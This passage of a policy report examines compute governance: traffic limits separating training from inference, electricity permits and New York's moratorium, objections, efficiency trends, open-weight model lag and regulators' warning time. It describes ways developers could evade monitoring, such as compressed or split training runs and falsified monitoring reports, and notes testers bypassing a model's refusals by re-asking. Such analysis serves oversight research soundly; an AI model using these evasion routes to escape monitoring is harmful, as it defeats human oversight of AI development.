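| Training with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
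| Generating images | Peaks of 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes per second |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated training from inference in every case, including the attempt to evade it with DiLoCo. One engineer would need roughly two weeks to install the monitoring software, which records only the amount of traffic and so reveals little about a company's models. Loading a model onto the chips is harmless but exceeded the limit because it sends a large burst of data, so the rules would need an exception for loading or a trusted machine to supervise it.

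The prototype relies on the operator's honesty because its software runs on the operator's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an average developer could make it report false figures. A regulator who distrusted the operator would need tamper-resistant hardware on every connection.

The limit may also be too low for a commercial data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, would send and receive about 1.4 megabytes per second. That exceeds their limit, though it is a tiny fraction of the roughly 260 gigabytes per second they estimate for ordinary training.

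Compressed training might fit under a limit high enough for a busy rack. At 1 megabyte per second, sending one full 32-bit update of a 671-billion-parameter model takes 31 days. The 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B would cut this to about five hours. If the sites synchronized every 500 steps, a run of 235,000 steps would need 470 updates, or about 100 days of sending. Nobody has shown that a model this large would train well with so little communication, and the calculation leaves out the updates each site has to receive. But it suggests the limit is much less secure against compressed training than the four-chip test implies.

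Developers could also get around a limit by using reinforcement learning, since most of its computing can run on chips that exchange little data. The limit also wouldn't restrict training within an approved group. Seventy-two B200s could perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. Google's current pods connect up to 9,600 chips, so a limit that applied only between pods would still let thousands of chips train together. Applying the limit within pods would require redesigning the hardware and could slow scientific simulations that need fast links.

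### Electricity

Governments already control much of a data center's power supply through permits and grid connections, so they could attach rules to large clusters without creating a new mechanism. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first US state to order a moratorium on large data centers. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the state's environmental agency must pause its review of incomplete applications for sites that can use at least 50 megawatts while another department studies the effects of such sites.

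The pause can last up to a year. Quartz (2026) reports that projects with all their permits can continue. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation* counts four very large data centers operating in the state and 39 with applications pending. As of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state*.

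*Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul issued the order to gain time to write rules that would protect the environment and people's utility bills. The order is not about the dangers of AI, and its threshold reflects that. A site just under 50 megawatts could hold 25,000 to 29,000 H100s and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 80 days. State legislators had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt limit, which the Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto (*Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers*, 2026). A site below that limit could still complete the same run in about six months.

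At the federal level, the Trump administration has used a power threshold to speed up data center projects rather than restrict them. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order from July 2025, offers faster permits to qualifying projects, defined partly as those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI and related computing. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress adopts safeguards. Their proposal reflects concerns about AI safety as well as jobs, electricity prices and the environment.

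Other electricity rules also serve purposes unrelated to AI risk. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 340 H100s, to report their energy use every year. These reports can help a regulator find sites, but a regulator cannot detect a training run from an annual total. Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6 covers customers that need 75 megawatts or more. In an emergency, the grid operator can make newly connected customers of this size reduce their demand or switch to backup generators.

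A government could use the same equipment to stop a dangerous training run. Cutting the power would work quickly at a site that depends on the grid, but it would also interrupt every other customer there. A site with its own turbines could keep running. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a power cut would only delay the run, and the developer could resume it at another site.

Permits may be more useful for gathering information. A state could refuse to connect a large data center unless the operator installed a fast power meter and declared what its chips were doing. Regulators could then check the readings for the regular rise and fall in power use that training produces. Most operators would probably accept a meter more readily than a moratorium. The requirement would apply only to sites that needed a new permit or connection, and a developer could avoid it by building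 in another state.

### The case against these rules

Some opponents of compute governance fear surveillance, because a government that monitors computing could learn a great deal about people's health, politics and private lives. Sastry and colleagues take this concern seriously and cite the critics Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard. They reply that rules can exclude ordinary computing. By their estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centers.

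The reply is convincing for Executive Order 14110, which covered at most 15 companies by the government's estimate. It is weaker for a limit of 16 H100s, which would cover university departments and small companies. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, and governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence on them.

Companies worry about revealing secrets. AI developers rarely disclose how much computing a model took, because a rival could use the figure to estimate the cost of catching up. Cloud companies keep data center details private for security reasons. A government database of training plans and cluster locations would be an obvious target for spies. The treaty would require much more disclosure than the US order. Developers would have to show an international body all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors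 could remember what they saw even though they could not take data away.

Control over computing could also give too much power to whoever holds it. Officials could deny chips to political opponents, and large companies could lobby for rules that keep out smaller competitors. Even a system that splits control among several parties gives each a veto over other people's work. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty they propose, but argue that the alternative is worse, because the first company to build a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivaled power. Only readers who already think such a system is likely soon will find that argument persuasive.

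Another objection is that the rules will burden harmless work. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a fixed threshold will cover more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper. It adds that if the government raises the threshold to spare them, the rules will miss smaller models that have become as capable as the old large ones.

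Sastry and colleagues argued that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was far beyond any start-up or university laboratory, because renting that much computing would cost at least $100 million. That minimum was too low because they calculated it from the size of GPT-4's training run. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million. The cost has since fallen with newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic, which supports the essay's point about fixed thresholds.

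The essay also argues that evaders can learn from a threshold exactly how to avoid a rule. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The initial definition covered only runs above 10²⁶ operations on a large cluster in a single data center, so a customer could avoid being reported by splitting the work among several data centers. Hyperdimensional compares attempts to control AI development to the war on drugs, in which prohibition drives the activity out of sight. It would prefer governments to build institutions that can cope with powerful AI wherever it comes from.

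Finally, the rules may not bind rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer might catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues conclude that the agreement must be global but acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign it. Sastry and colleagues also warn that US export controls on chips encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would weaken future US influence.

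This objection is strongest against a ban, because a country that follows one loses its lead if others ignore it. It is weaker against reporting rules, because spending a few hundred hours a year on forms does little to help a company's foreign competitors catch up.

### Safeguards

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

1. Exclude small-scale AI computing and chips that are not meant for AI.
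2. Collect only the information that regulators need, and develop technology that protects privacy.
3. Restrict computing in advance only where penalties after the event would be inadequate, as with a catastrophe that no company could pay for.
4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Limit regulators' powers by law, with public consultation, protection for whistleblowers, independent oversight and the right to challenge decisions in court.

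The 2024 proposal followed some of this advice by covering few companies, keeping their reports confidential and inviting public comment on the thresholds. Scher and colleagues' treaty departs from the first safeguard because they believe a higher limit would let someone train a dangerous model in secret.

The list does not define where small-scale computing ends. Sastry and colleagues say that governments may need other tools if linked gaming chips become good enough for dangerous training, but they do not say when a government should extend the rules to such chips instead. Their third safeguard also does not specify who decides whether restrictions in advance are justified, and people who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe will disagree about that too.

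Some of the privacy technology does not exist yet. Sastry and colleagues hope for chips that could let a regulator check whether a computation followed the rules without learning anything else about it. Until manufacturers can build these chips securely, inspectors who want strong evidence will have to see more of a company's work.

An annual review could raise or lower a threshold, but the proposal includes no criteria for deciding which. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is fast enough to respond to a new training method, but it lets one official make work illegal around the world for a month.

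Courts and independent inspectors can restrain a national regulator if they are free to rule against the government. Sastry and colleagues describe these protections mainly for domestic rules. Under the treaty, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that oversees the technical body, and the draft provides no court where a company in a third country could challenge their decisions.

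## Checking what the rules miss as training gets cheaper

A rule that applies above a fixed number of chips, operations or megawatts covers less each year, because developers keep learning to get the same capability from less computing. In three years, half a megawatt could be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 37 megawatts today. Many people who want an existing capability will not need to train a model, since the best downloadable models in 2026 were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. New capabilities still tend to appear first at companies with a great deal of computing power, so a government that watches large sites gets some warning.

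### How fast a training run shrinks

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days on H100s needs 34 to 40 megawatts for the whole facility, or about 37. Better training methods and data reduce the number of operations a given capability takes, which researchers call an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Better chips reduce the energy each operation takes. Suppose the first improves 3 times a year and the second 1.4 times. If the run still lasts 100 days, its power falls by a factor of 4.2 a year:

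Power after *t* years = 37 megawatts ÷ (3 × 1.4)ᵗ

That gives about 9 megawatts after one year, 2 megawatts after two years and 0.5 megawatts after three. A half-megawatt site needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets.

The factor of 1.4 is Epoch AI's current estimate for leading AI chips. Using its rate of 1.26 for a larger set of chips raises the three-year result only to 0.7 megawatts. A developer who had to keep using H100s would get no hardware gain and need about 1.4 megawatts.

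The factor of 3 is much less certain. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, and Ho now considers it too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists no newer estimate. Ho's range gives very different answers:

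| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 13 MW | 4.7 MW | 1.7 MW |
| 3 times | 9 MW | 2.1 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 10 times | 2.6 MW | 190 kW | 13 kW |
| 50 times | 0.5 MW | 8 kW | 0.1 kW |

The last figure is absurd, since a single H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts. Nobody should extend the highest rate over several years.

Other estimates span the same range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress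 Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far.

A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that the result depends largely on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could then match them with less compute even without much progress in the field. The objection is a good one, but a regulator should still care about the higher figure, because if a wasteful run is the first to reach a dangerous capability, the second developer to reach it may need far less power.

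All these estimates rely on limited data. Few developers disclose their training compute, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and developers can tune models to do well on them. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a 240-million-fold improvement in efficiency per year.

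### What the efficiency gains depend on

If training had become 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a gain that large. He thinks a large part of it came from better data, including text generated by stronger models to train weaker ones.

Some of the gain may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. By Ho's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.2 times a year, most of it from two changes in method. The largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extension covers five orders of magnitude.

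If this is right, the half-megawatt figure understates the power an evader would need, because smaller runs benefit less from methods that work best at large scale. Gains from synthetic data are limited for a different reason: the developer first needs access to a stronger model. Both explanations suggest that cheap training runs follow expensive ones rather than replace them.

### Why the largest runs keep growing

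Leading developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models, not to save money. Researchers combine the two sources of improvement in a measure called effective compute:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With a threefold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold. After three years of this, starting from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 100 days, the results are:

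| | Training compute | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the original model | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.5 MW |
| Training the largest new model | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1,700 MW |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" lets more developers afford a given capability, and the "performance effect" lets each developer do more with the same budget. In the paper's example, the developer with the most compute reaches a new capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it after further efficiency gains, by which time the leader has developed something better. A government that watches the largest developers should therefore see a dangerous capability before it spreads.

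The argument assumes that the developer using the most computing power has methods about as good as everyone else's. That was not true in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and only 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, but GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability, and Grok 4 scored 147. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, and the scores' margins of error overlap. Still, someone who watched only the largest training run would have missed the model with the higher score.

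A lead also has to be useful for defense. A software company with early access to a strong model can repair its programs before attackers get one like it. Vaccines take longer to develop than software patches, so the same lead would help less against someone designing a pathogen.

### Capability from later training

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in post-training, developers shape what it does, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could match a model that cost $200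 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI used these methods on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, partly because it faced pressure from competitors and the methods were hard to apply to a larger model. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute.

Developers can make such a saving only once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Once it passed that level, tripling it would more than double the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

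Evidence from 2026 fits that expectation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, so nearly three years of progress had come almost entirely from post-training. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. We can't tell from these figures how much compute each model took.

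The size of a final training run also leaves out the compute used for the experiments that made it possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship training run shrank. A regulator who measured only final runs would have seen the smaller run and missed the growth in spending.

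The importance of this research compute is disputed. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the change to AI doing research work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this.

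Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half, and he takes this as an argument for regulating research compute. The exponents are assumptions, though he says his main result does not depend on them. If he is right, large clusters remain important even when the final training run is small.

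### More thinking and imitation

A developer can improve a finished model's answers with more inference, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. This could lift a model trained below a legal threshold to the level of one trained above it, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. But improvement tends to level off, and a model of GPT-4's ability probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. Lawmakers would struggle to write inference into a threshold, because the amount depends on how each user runs the model.

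Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute. Part of the saving comes from the usual way of counting, which leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps a developer catch up with existing models but does not by itself produce a capability that no earlier model had. It also requires the teacher's outputs, so the owner of a closed model has some chance of noticing a customer who collects them on a large scale.

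### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Ansari reports that adapting such a model by fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, took an estimated 86 times as much. Under the assumptions used for the 37-megawatt run, 1,100 H100s drawing 1.6 megawatts of IT power could have trained Kimi K2.5 in 100 days.

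The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, where a delay gives defenders time to prepare. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that an attacker has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The models' safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again.

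Other measurements suggest a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put open models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability in October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's result because closed models had improved sharply in the spring.

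A model several months behind can still do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defense

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in Ansari). She concluded that fixed compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, partly because they ignore the gains a model can make during inference.

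In *Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024), Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. A regulator can then test what those models do. Heim and Koessler called thresholds "one tool among many" and suggested combining them with capability tests or the number of users.

Events since then support Hooker's view that compute is a poor measure of risk. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-5 would have fallen below the US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Kimi K2.5 fell below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A second check can clear harmless models that exceed a threshold, but a dangerous model that falls below it gets no second check. The EU partly avoids this problem because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

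The filter will also select more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler's defense therefore holds if the regulator uses the filter to decide which developers to question first and can also examine models that the filter missed.

A limit based on effective compute, which Heim and Koessler considered highly promising, would account for better methods. Pachocki's proposal to base common limits on pretraining loss has a similar advantage, because loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies also use different test data, which makes their figures hard to compare. A regulator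 can estimate compute from chips and electricity, but can learn a model's loss only by testing the model or trusting its developer.

### Whether inference still needs large sites

Even if training runs shrink, large sites could still matter because running models also takes computing power. Whether they do depends on how many copies of a model a harmful use requires.

AISI allowed each attempt on its simulated networks up to 100 million tokens. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each token takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so a full attempt takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Chips often run at a small fraction of their peak speed when generating text. At 3% utilization, 16 H100s drawing 23 kilowatts could finish an attempt in about two hours. Ten thousand attempts a day would need about 13,600 H100s and 20 megawatts of IT power. The requirement is probably lower, because software can reuse much of the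 earlier computation when a model rereads the same text.

A single hacker, or one person seeking a model's help with a pathogen, doesn't need a large computing site. An organization that wants to attack thousands of targets at once, or run a large automated research laboratory, needs one if it wants results quickly. A regulator could look for such sites with the methods that work for training clusters. However, inference lacks the regular power swings of training, and an operator can divide the work among many small buildings without slowing it down.

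Inference is becoming more efficient too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Total demand may keep the largest sites busy, but a given harmful use requires a smaller site than it used to.

### A test for regulators

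For each capability that worries it, a government can ask how long after the capability first appears someone would still need a site large enough to find. If improvement in training were the only route, the answer would be:

Years of warning = ln(first run's power ÷ smallest findable power) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain × yearly hardware gain)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The table uses IT power, a hardware gain of 1.4, and two possible limits on what investigators can find. The first limit is 10 megawatts, which was enough for image-recognition software to find every site in one small test. The second is 100 megawatts, roughly where Epoch AI's list begins.

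| First run | Findable above | Warning at 3 times a year | Warning at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MW (10²⁶ FLOP on H100s) | 10 MW | 9 months | 5 months |
| 142 MW (Grok 4's estimated compute on H100s) | 10 MW | 22 months | 12 months |
| 142 MW | 100 MW | 3 months | 2 months |
| 1,000 MW | 10 MW | 38 months | 21 months |
| 1,000 MW | 100 MW | 19 months | 10 months |

For a run the size of Grok 4, detecting 10-megawatt sites instead of only 100-megawatt ones gives the regulator another 10 to 19 months. The table is optimistic for the regulator, however, because it assumes that the second developer is no more efficient than the general trend and that nobody splits the run among several sites.

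Releasing a model's weights ends the warning period early. If a comparable open-weight model appears after four to seven months, most of the longer periods in the table no longer matter, because users can download the model instead of training one. Limits on training sites would then give defenders against hacking about half a year to repair their software. But if a use is dangerous only when thousands of copies run at once, an attacker might still need a site that could be found for years after the weights are public.
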